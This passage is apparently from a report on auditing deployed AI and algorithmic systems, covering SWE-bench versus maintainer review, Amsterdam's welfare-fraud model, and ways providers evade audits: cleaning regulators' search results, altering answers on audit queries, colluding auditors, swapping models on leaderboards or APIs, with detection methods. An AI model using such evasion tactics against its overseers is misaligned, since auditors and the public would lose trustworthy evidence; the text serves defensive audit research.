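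People may reject software changes that have passed every automatic test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, with the judgement of people who maintain such software. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who wrote them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that inconsistency, METR found that the AI systems' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic test.

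The maintainers objected to untidy code as well as faults that the automatic test had missed. The AI systems had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer normally would. The newest system dated from 2025. The maintainers' review was also hypothetical, since nobody was going to use the changes. It is good evidence that the automatic test was more lenient than the maintainers, but weaker evidence of how useful the systems were in daily work.

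### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The measured bias of Amsterdam's Smart Check model reversed when the city started using it. The city built the model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so the city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher proportion uncovering a problem. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, obtained the model and had the city run tests on the confidential data.

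The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. The classifier in the table above is right in 89% of its alarms at a prevalence of 50%, but it would be right in only 38% if the prevalence were 7%.

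The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account of the joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

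The city changed the weight of each past case and retrained the model. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among the remaining cases. The difference by nationality almost disappeared. Before the pilot, the city wrote in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than a member of staff would.

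In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at identifying the right ones. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, having spent an estimated €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

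Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for a population with far fewer positive cases than the training data. That would explain the extra investigations, a problem the city could have fixed by raising the threshold, but it does not readily explain why the bias changed direction.

Part of the change could be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 16.5% of them and 13.5% of the men. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.5 to 6.5 percentage points, so the data would be compatible with no bias. The city faced similar uncertainty in its own decision. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

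The two published accounts disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two. Without a parallel review, a change in the applicants could be mistaken for a change in the model. The city did have an earlier measurement of its caseworkers, which showed that they had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. It returned to caseworker screening when it dropped Smart Check.

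### Finding the cause

An auditor can start by rescoring a random sample of cases from the system's logs, without asking the company to change anything. The auditor runs the original inputs through the system as it was set up for the test, and has experts decide the right answer for each case without seeing the system's output. Comparing the new outputs, the logged outputs, the experts' answers and the final decisions helps to separate the causes of any gap between test results and performance in use.

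| What the auditor finds | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The new outputs differ from the logged ones | Settings, or a different version of the model |
| The outputs match, but are wrong more often than in the test | Population |
| The outputs are as accurate as in the test, but the final decisions are worse | Human response |

A difference between test results and performance in use may have several causes at once. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on different days. When Wang and colleagues repeated their questions through the API, one answer was right and the other wrong in about 3% of comparisons between two runs. The auditor should therefore run each case several times before concluding that the settings caused a difference. Experts disagree too, as METR's maintainers did with earlier decisions, so a second expert should judge some of the cases. Korom and colleagues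 did this for about a quarter of theirs.

In a **silent trial**, also called shadow mode, the system processes live cases alongside the existing process, but nobody who makes decisions sees its output. This tests the system on the real population and flow of data without letting its mistakes hurt anyone. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a trial in the UK's National Health Service, where staff used the hidden results to choose the software's settings before radiologists relied on it. Practice varies, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, notes that there is no formal guidance on running silent trials in healthcare. Silent trials also cannot show how people will respond to the system's output, because the people making decisions do not see it.

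The organisation should next pilot the system in stages, first showing its output to a few users, preferably chosen at random, and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who work without it. Penda's pilot is a good model because both groups treated patients in the same clinics during the same weeks. The organisation should decide beforehand what result would make it stop or expand the pilot. It should also allow time for users to settle in, because Penda's tool would have looked almost useless after one month.

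Auditors can judge performance in use by following outcomes, such as whether a hospital's patients get healthier, or whether a welfare office pays the right people without harassing them. *AI as an intervention* argues for working backwards from such goals when choosing what to measure, and regards randomised trials as the best test, though an expensive one. Outcomes take time to appear and can be hard to collect. Penda's follow-up calls, for example, reached only about 39% of patients.

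### How many cases to compare

Suppose the system was 90% accurate in the test, and the auditor wants to know whether accuracy in use has dropped to 85%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real, known as 80% power. The number of cases needed in each sample is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 682

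To detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85%, an auditor needs about 680 cases from the test and another 680 from live use. This assumes a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (z = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real (z = 0.84). Detecting a smaller drop, from 90% to 88%, takes about 3,800 cases in each sample.

These numbers apply to one overall comparison. An auditor who wants to detect the same drop separately for men and women needs 680 men and 680 women from the test, and the same numbers from live use. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85% takes about 680 truly positive cases in each sample. If 5% of cases are positive, the auditor would have to draw about 13,600 cases at random for each sample. Amsterdam's pilot, with 1,600 applications, was too small to detect a drop of that size.

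### When only the flagged cases have answers

Organisations usually investigate only the cases that a system flags, so the auditor learns which cases were wrongly flagged but not which positive cases the system missed.

In a hypothetical case, the classifier from the table screens 1,000 welfare applications, 50 of which contain a serious error. It flags 135, and investigators confirm errors in 40. Nobody checks the other 865, which include the 10 errors it missed. An auditor who uses only the investigated cases gets an accuracy of 40/135, or 30%, and may conclude that performance has fallen sharply since the test. If the auditor instead assumes that the classifier was right about the other 865, the result is 905/1,000, or 90.5%, slightly above the true 89.5%.

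The second mistake is harder to notice. If the classifier's sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, it would miss 30 of the 50 errors, but the auditor would still calculate an accuracy of 90.5%, because every missed error would count as a correct decision. The only warning would be that investigators confirmed 17% of alarms instead of 30%, and an auditor could easily attribute that drop to a change in the applicants.

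To avoid this, the organisation has to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. If it checks one in five of the 865, or 173, each missed error it finds represents five. It would find two on average, which gives the correct estimate of 10. But there is about an 11% chance that it would find none, and the classifier would then appear to have caught every error. With 10,000 applications, it would find about 20 on average, and the estimate would be much more reliable.

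Checks that staff choose for themselves can't reliably show whether a model misses a larger share of errors in one group than in another. Under Amsterdam's procedure, an employee could refer an unflagged application for investigation. If employees did this more often for one nationality, they would find more of the errors that the model had missed in that group. The model would then seem less sensitive for that group than for the others, even if it missed the same share of errors in every group.

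In hospitals, the system's output can also change the recorded outcome that the auditor later compares it with. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counted as not having it. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the alert would then count as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. A correct alert can also be recorded as a false alarm if a doctor acts on it and treats the infection before it damages any organs. A silent trial avoids both problems because no doctor sees the alert.

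Checking unflagged cases burdens the people concerned, especially in welfare, where an investigation can delay a payment or involve a home visit. Amsterdam's first trial suggests a less intrusive method. Its experts re-examined past applications without affecting anyone's benefits, and they could have done the same for a random sample of applications the model had not flagged.

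## Detecting answers altered for the auditor

In 2024, Japanese regulators were checking how well Meta dealt with scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They searched for keywords in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of the advertisements on its platforms. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Staff wrote that the aim was to make such material "not findable" by officials or reporters. Reuters reported this in December 2025 from internal Meta documents, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2025).

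Within a few months, Meta's staff were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a week, and then none for four days. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. The ministry responsible declined to comment, so nobody outside it knows whether the cleaner searches influenced the decision. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

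Meta's spokesperson replied that this was not misleading, because staff removed the scams from the platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did protect some users, but the regulators were treating their searches as a sample of all the advertising in Japan, and Meta made that sample unrepresentative by cleaning it first. If there were 10,000 scams and the regulators' keywords found 500 of them, deleting those 500 would cut the total by 5% and the regulators' count by 100%. Similarly, Volkswagen had earlier sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then.

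The EU is still investigating how Meta handles scams. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission: Meta likely broke the law by allowing scam ads* that the announcement focused on how Meta assesses and reduces the risk from scam advertisements.

An auditor who sends queries to a hiring or lending model has the same problem as the Japanese regulators. The company can often tell which queries belong to the audit, because the auditor has announced the audit or uses a special connection. It can then answer those queries fairly and leave the system unchanged for everyone else.

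### How few answers have to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many answers a company would have to alter. They considered a system that accepts or rejects people, and an auditor who measures the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Let *d* be the system's true gap on the audit set, ε the largest gap the auditor allows, and *n*<sub>min</sub> the number of people in the smaller group. A company whose system would fail has to change at least this many answers to pass:

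⌈(|*d*| − ε) × *n*<sub>min</sub>⌉

The vertical bars mean that the direction of the gap doesn't matter, and the outer brackets mean rounding up.

Changing one answer shifts one group's acceptance rate by 1 divided by the size of that group. No single change can therefore move the gap by more than 1/*n*<sub>min</sub>, where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group. The company has to move the gap by |*d*| − ε, so it must change at least (|*d*| − ε)*n*<sub>min</sub> answers.

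With 400 queries split equally between two groups, each changed answer moves the gap by 1/200, or 0.005. A company whose gap exceeds the limit by 0.01 can pass by changing two answers. If one group had only 40 queries, changing a single answer in that group would be enough, because it would move the gap by 0.025. Auditors can make manipulation harder by querying equal numbers from each group.

Even if no answers were altered, an audit of this size could not reliably detect an excess of 0.01, so the two-answer example is less alarming than it sounds. If both groups' acceptance rates are near 30%, random sampling typically shifts the measured gap by about 0.046. Larger alterations are more worrying, because ten changed answers out of 400 can hide an excess of 0.05, and forty can hide an excess of 0.20.

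### Checking answers through the public service

A verification query is an input whose true answer the auditor already knows from another channel. If a lender has a public website, the auditor can apply there as an ordinary customer and later send the same application through the audit connection. A different answer suggests that the company is treating the auditor specially. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching at least one altered answer as:

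1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *n* is the number of queries in the audit set, *m* is the number of answers the company changed, *k* is the number of verification queries, and *q* is the probability that the company cannot tell a verification query from the others. Each verification query has a probability of *q* × *m*/*n* of exposing a change, so the part in brackets is the probability that it does not. Raising that to the power *k* gives the probability that none of the verification queries exposes a change.

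The table applies both formulas to 400 queries split equally between two groups, assuming that the company recognises none of the verification queries (*q* = 1).

| Excess gap hidden | Answers changed | Caught with 5 verification queries | With 20 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| 0.20 | 40 | 41% | 88% | over 99% |

A modest number of verification queries thus gives good protection against a company that hides a large disparity, but little protection if the disparity is small. To have a 95% chance of catching a company that changed only two answers, the auditor would need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 queries in advance. The check is also weaker if the company can recognise verification queries. If it can pick out half of them, an auditor using 20 verification queries has a 64% chance of catching a company that changed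 40 answers, down from 88%.

The method works only if the auditor can use the service without being recognised. Nobody can query an employer's private hiring tool that way, although real applicants could share the decisions they received. The public service and the audit connection must also run the same system with the same settings, or the auditor will mistake an innocent difference for deceit.

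Chatbots are harder still to check, because their answers vary between runs. At the 3% mismatch rate that Wang and colleagues found, an auditor who sent 20 verification queries to an honest company would see at least one mismatch nearly half the time. The auditor should send each query several times through both channels and look for a consistent difference.

Godinot and colleagues also suggest paying members of the public to label the verification queries. This is easier to arrange, but the labels give the correct answers, which may differ from the system's usual answers. An ordinary error by the system would then look like manipulation.

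The same idea would have helped in Japan, where regulators could have kept some search terms secret, used them rarely and from ordinary accounts, and compared the results with those for the terms Meta knew about.

### Knowing what good answers look like

An auditor without a second set of the company's answers may still know what the right answers are. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has correctly labelled examples, such as posts that a moderation system should clearly allow. The auditor checks that the gap is small enough and that the system's error rate is below a set limit. A company that changes answers to close the gap will often make some right answers wrong, which can push its error rate above that of a competent model.

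The auditor has to keep the examples secret, because a company that knows both checks can find a set of answers that passes them and send it. Such a set must exist for the audit to make sense, since otherwise the auditor could fail the company without sending a query. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this holds for any prior knowledge the company also has, so a public dataset, however large, gives the auditor no protection.

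Even secret examples help only if the correct answers differ between the groups. Suppose equal shares of men and women deserve a loan, but a lender's model rejects too many women. Altering its answers to close the gap in approval rates would make them more accurate. The paper proves that in this case the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation from the error rate. The chance rises as the gap in the correct answers grows relative to the error limit, and it approaches certainty when almost any set of answers that treated the groups equally would exceed the limit. This calculation assumes that every model within the error limit is equally likely, because the auditor has no better information.

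The researchers tested the method on models that use 2018 census data to predict whether people in Minnesota have a job, and on models that judge photographs of celebrities, for example whether the person is smiling. They measured gaps by race for the employment models and by gender for the photograph models. Without an error limit, a simulated company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set the limit at the error rate of the best model they had trained and varied the audit from 100 to 5,000 examples. For smiling, the gap the company could hide shrank to zero as the audit grew. In the other three cases they reported, the company could still hide some unfairness in the largest audits.

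Smiling is easy to judge, so good models have similar error rates and the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. Employment is harder to predict, and good models' error rates vary more. Suppose error rates range from 10% to 20% when companies answer honestly, and the auditor sets the limit at 20%. In an audit of 400 answers, a company with a 10% error rate could then change 40 correct answers to wrong ones without exceeding the limit, which can hide an excess gap of 0.20.

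With a stricter limit, an auditor would accuse honest companies with mediocre models of cheating. The paper rules out false alarms only by assuming that every honest model falls within the limit, which a real auditor cannot be sure of. A high error rate is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence of deceit. In hiring, the auditor may not be able to use the method, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

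### Hiding the audit set

In both of these methods, the company may still know exactly which answers count towards the result. Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol, R²esPIR, to hide this from the company:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code that lets the auditor detect any later change to the table.
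3. The auditor secretly chooses 400 of the applications at random, adds a few verification queries and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the verification queries against their known answers.

The third step relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's table without revealing which entry. The auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a one for the part of the table that holds the wanted answer and zeros for the rest. The company cannot read the list, but it can multiply its table by the encrypted numbers. The zeros cancel every other part of the table, and only the auditor can decrypt what is left.

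An auditor could also make manipulation harder by openly demanding all 2,000 answers. Under R²esPIR, the company reveals only about 400, so the auditor learns less about a model that may be a trade secret.

A company that doesn't know which answers count has to make the whole candidate set look fair, with a margin in case the auditor happens to draw an unfavourable sample. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it changes enough answers to bring the gap in the candidate set below the limit by a safety margin. The number of changes they calculate is:

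⌈(|*d*<sub>C</sub>| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/*n*<sub>min</sub>)) × *N*<sub>min</sub>⌉

Here *d*<sub>C</sub> is the true gap in the candidate set, *N*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in that set, and δ is the risk of failing that the company accepts. The square root is the safety margin, and it shrinks as the audit set grows. This number is enough to pass with the stated confidence, but unlike the number from the first formula, it is not a proven minimum.

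Suppose the auditor draws the 400 queries in the earlier audit, with its limit of 0.05 and true gap of 0.06, from a candidate set of 2,000 split equally between the groups. For 95% confidence, the safety margin is about 0.21. This is larger than the limit, so the company cannot meet the condition however many answers it changes. It can at most remove the whole gap, which takes 0.06 × 1,000 = 60 changes. Twenty verification queries would catch a company that made these changes about 46% of the time, compared with 10% for a company that changed two answers in a known set of 400.

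The researchers applied their formulas to models they had trained on three datasets. They assumed that the company wanted to hide half of its gap, that each verification query had an 80% chance of going unrecognised (*q* = 0.8), and that the candidate set was twice as large as the audit set. The table shows how often 50 verification queries would catch the company.

| Task and groups compared | True gap | Known audit set | Hidden audit set |
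|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS data), race | 0.164 | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data), gender | 0.148 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit-card default, gender | 0.028 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 0.008 | 2% | 3% |

For small gaps, hiding the audit set roughly doubled the chance of detection because the simulated company altered twice as large a share of its answers. The safety margin exceeded the limit in every case, so the company removed its whole gap instead of half. The researchers calculated these rates from the formula rather than counting detections in trial audits. The rates would be lower against a company that changed fewer answers and accepted a greater risk of failing. The hate speech result is poor because the gap was tiny and the smaller language group made up only about 8% of the data.

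The protocol is easy to run. The company does not have to modify its model, and looking up one answer in a one-gibibyte table took about 0.12 seconds. But a regulator would need the power to require it, and the candidate set has to resemble the system's actual users. The company also knows that the whole candidate set belongs to the audit, so it can still alter answers throughout the set. The auditor still needs verification queries to detect this.

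If the company ran its model on encrypted queries, it would not need to see a candidate set, but this is still slow and often requires changes to the model. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware can instead tie the answers to a particular model.

None of these methods helps if a company games the measure while answering truthfully. A platform might replace harmful posts with reworded versions that do the same harm but score lower on the auditor's test. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) proposes grouping versions that do the same harm and giving each the highest score in its group, so that rewording a post doesn't lower its score. The paper tests this only on artificial data, and auditors would first have to agree on which versions do the same harm.

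### When an auditor works for the company

The defences so far assume an honest auditor, which is a riskier assumption when many organisations share an audit. A hospital, an employer and a charity may each have a few hundred realistic queries, too few to measure the gap between groups well, and privacy rules may stop them from pooling the records. They can instead share how many people from each group they asked about and how many of those received a favourable decision. Adding up these totals gives the same gap as one auditor would find with all the queries. But participants can't check each other's totals, and one of them may be working for the company.

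*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 honest auditors testing a language model that labels online comments as toxic. The model flagged 20.8% of comments mentioning Christians and 43.6% of those mentioning Muslims, a gap of 22.8 percentage points. When the auditors exchanged totals once, two colluding auditors who reported invented totals were enough to bring the estimated gap within the 5-point limit.

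The usual remedy is to ignore extreme reports, for instance by taking the median, but this can make the audit less representative by excluding an honest hospital with unusual patients. Auditopus, a system by Biswas and colleagues, therefore compares each auditor's reports with its own earlier ones. Every auditor sends 300 queries in each round and reports its totals. An honest auditor draws its queries at random from the same collection each time, so its figures should vary only by chance. A colluding auditor that keeps adjusting its figures to cancel out the honest ones will be less consistent.

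The system checks the mix of the two groups in each report and the rate of favourable decisions for each group. It measures how many standard deviations each of these three figures lies from what the auditor's earlier reports predict, and takes the largest as a suspicion score *S*, capped at 8. It then gives the report a weight of 1/(1 + *S*)². A report with a score of 1 keeps a quarter of its weight, and one with a score of 8 keeps about 1%. Honest reports lose weight too, but usually much less than invented ones.

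The researchers tested this on a second model, which predicts people's occupations from short biographies, with 1 to 19 colluding auditors alongside the 20 honest ones. In all three versions of the test, the gap was above the limit, so every pass was a mistake.

| Method of combining the reports | Unfair model passed |
|---|---|
| Adding up all totals | 97% of audits |
| Averaging after dropping the extremes | 41% |
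| Median | 24% |
| Auditopus | 3% |

Auditopus made mistakes only in the version where the true gap was 6.3 points, just above the limit. It passed the model in 20% of those audits when 19 of the 39 auditors were colluding. It never passed the model in the versions with gaps of 14.8 and 27.2 points.

These results depend on favourable assumptions. They assume that the company cannot distinguish honest auditors' queries from ordinary use, and so answers them truthfully, and that someone has approved every auditor, so one colluder cannot join under several names. They also assume that colluding auditors do not coordinate, though a company that had recruited several of them could presumably arrange this. The system never compares an auditor's totals with the model's actual answers, so consistency does not prove honesty. A regulator with the legal power to see the underlying records could make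 that comparison by asking each auditor for a random sample of its queries and sending them to the model again.

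## Checking that the audited system is the one in service

An auditor can get accurate results from a system and still mislead readers if the public uses a different version or the company later changes the one tested. This problem affected academic research on Facebook in 2020 and a public ranking of AI models in 2025.

### An election study during temporary measures

During the 2020 US election, a team of academics and Meta employees studied how the algorithms that select and order posts in Facebook and Instagram feeds affected users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, and compared them with users who kept the default algorithm. Users of the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy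 content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that time Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson had helped to write. One demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts with keywords about election fraud. Meta withdrew that one on 30 November, before the experiment ended, and restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.

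In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a critique published in Science, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset on news links and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower in the months after the election. They argue that the temporary changes may therefore account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

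For a rough estimate of how much, suppose the changes cut untrustworthy content by 24% from 3 November, and people saw about the same number of posts each week. Under its ordinary settings, the algorithmic feed would then still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but about 32% less instead of 41%. This estimate is only illustrative, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge in false election claims may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

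According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and stood by their conclusions. They had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. But *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, another critique, points out that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the temporary measures. Meta said it had been open about them. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

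The reply correctly describes what the experiment measured, but most readers wanted to know about Facebook's ordinary feed. Bagchi and colleagues do not accuse Meta of changing the feed to influence the study, but they warn that a company could. The experiment's researchers had registered their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. With a dated list of those changes, the researchers could have analysed the weeks before and after each one separately.

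### The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard

The website LMArena publishes a ranking of AI models based on votes by people who compare answers from two models and choose the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download.

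LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. The experimental model dropped to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for style. The released model ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's promise to update its policies so the confusion would not recur.

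The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the list had nearly the same score. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained the model on test questions and blamed uneven results elsewhere on services that were still setting it up. Faulty setup might explain some poor results, but the leaderboard score came from a different model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

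LMArena could check the result because Meta had published the released model's weights. When a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders usually have to infer which model they are using from the answers they get.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Asking the model what it is does not help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could often name their family and developer, but gave reliable technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make a model identify itself as another company's. Auditors also cannot expect two copies of the same model to produce identical wording. The researchers sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with random variation turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Differences between chips and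 software were enough to change the text.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compared the whole pattern of answers with a two-sample test, a statistical check on whether two collections could have come from the same source. Their method works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, for example 25 passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. The auditor collects about 10 answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and about 10 from the service, using the same settings for both.
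3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word).
4. The auditor averages these counts for pairs within the trusted sample (*A*), pairs within the service's sample (*B*) and pairs with one answer from each (*C*).
5. The auditor calculates the distance between the samples, *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
6. To find out how large this distance can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly mixes the two samples, splits them at random and recalculates it. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the service differs.

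If both samples come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose pairs of trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, pairs from the service at 16, and mixed pairs at 11. The distance is then 12 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 6. The service's high average would mean that its answers vary less than they should.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They quantised some, rounding the weights to save memory, and gave others a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies AI-written text. With 10 answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4%. It was much lower for the mildest rounding, from 32 bits per number to 16.

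They then tested 31 commercial services that nine companies offered in summer 2024, each based on one of four Llama models from Meta. Each test cost less than $1. To avoid penalising mild rounding, they flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit model. They flagged 11 services, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as an OpenAI model did.

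One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says the team did not share its results with any provider before publication. The team also released its software and much of its data, so others can check the work.

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why or which model is better. Distances between services were only moderately related to differences in their accuracy on a programming task. An auditor who finds a difference should therefore repeat the audit's measurements before saying that its finding no longer holds.

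### Where the comparison fails

A provider can hide a cheaper model by using it for only some queries. If a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the answers comes from the substitute, the average features of the service's answers move only *f* of the way towards the substitute's. The test measures a squared distance, so its expected value falls to *f*² of what it would be under full substitution. At 20% substitution, that is 4%, and Cai and colleagues found that the test then flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one.

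They also got weaker results than Gao and colleagues on smaller models. Even when the rounded version gave every answer, the test detected it less than 20% of the time. A program trained to recognise writing style did no better than guessing, although similar programs can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Standard benchmarks were little help either. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its rounded version 77.8%.

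An auditor can learn more from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens than from its text, because small changes in the weights alter those probabilities. But they also vary slightly between chips and software versions, and the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. The company also controls whether anyone can see the probabilities. In March 2025, 4 of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not return them, and the other 7 returned no more than the top 20.

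Repeating a prompt can also alert a dishonest provider, which may then send the auditor's queries to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test whose queries look like ordinary use. It ranks the service's answer to each prompt among answers from the auditor's own copy of the model. If both run the same model, the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. If they cluster, the models probably differ. With few queries, the test detected rounding, harmful fine-tuning and complete substitution better than earlier methods. Like tests based on probabilities, it requires a copy of the genuine model, which outside auditors rarely have for the leading commercial models.

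### Checking resellers

Resellers of AI models can profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. An auditor can check for this without the model's weights by comparing the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the two-sample test to three unofficial resellers. At one, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones on tests of mathematics and science. Passing would not certify a reseller, according to the paper, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

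*KBF* (2026) identifies a model by its "knowledge boundary", the line between what it knows and what it doesn't. Across 16 commercial services from eight model families, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. This is strong evidence that the method detects substitutions, but weaker evidence that it rarely raises false alarms, because a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 16 comparisons.

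Both methods assume that the official service is genuine. They can detect when a reseller swaps the model, but not when the developer quietly replaces its own model, because the reference changes too.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptography and special hardware can tie a service to a particular model more firmly than statistics can. They usually start with a cryptographic commitment, in which the company runs the model file through a hash function during the audit. The function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing even one weight changes the code, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same code. The auditor records the code and can later check whether a file is the one from the audit. The company can mix a secret random number into the calculation so that outsiders can't use the code to test whether its model is a particular open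 one.

Hashing even a large model takes little computation. But a commitment covers only what was hashed, so a company that commits to the weights alone can still change the filters, the hidden instructions or the cut-off score. A matching hash also does not prove that customers' queries go to the hashed file.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model. The company runs the model on the input and generates a proof that it did each step of the calculation with the committed weights. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment. In theory, this would settle whether an answer came from the audited model, but generating the proof takes far more computation than generating the answer.

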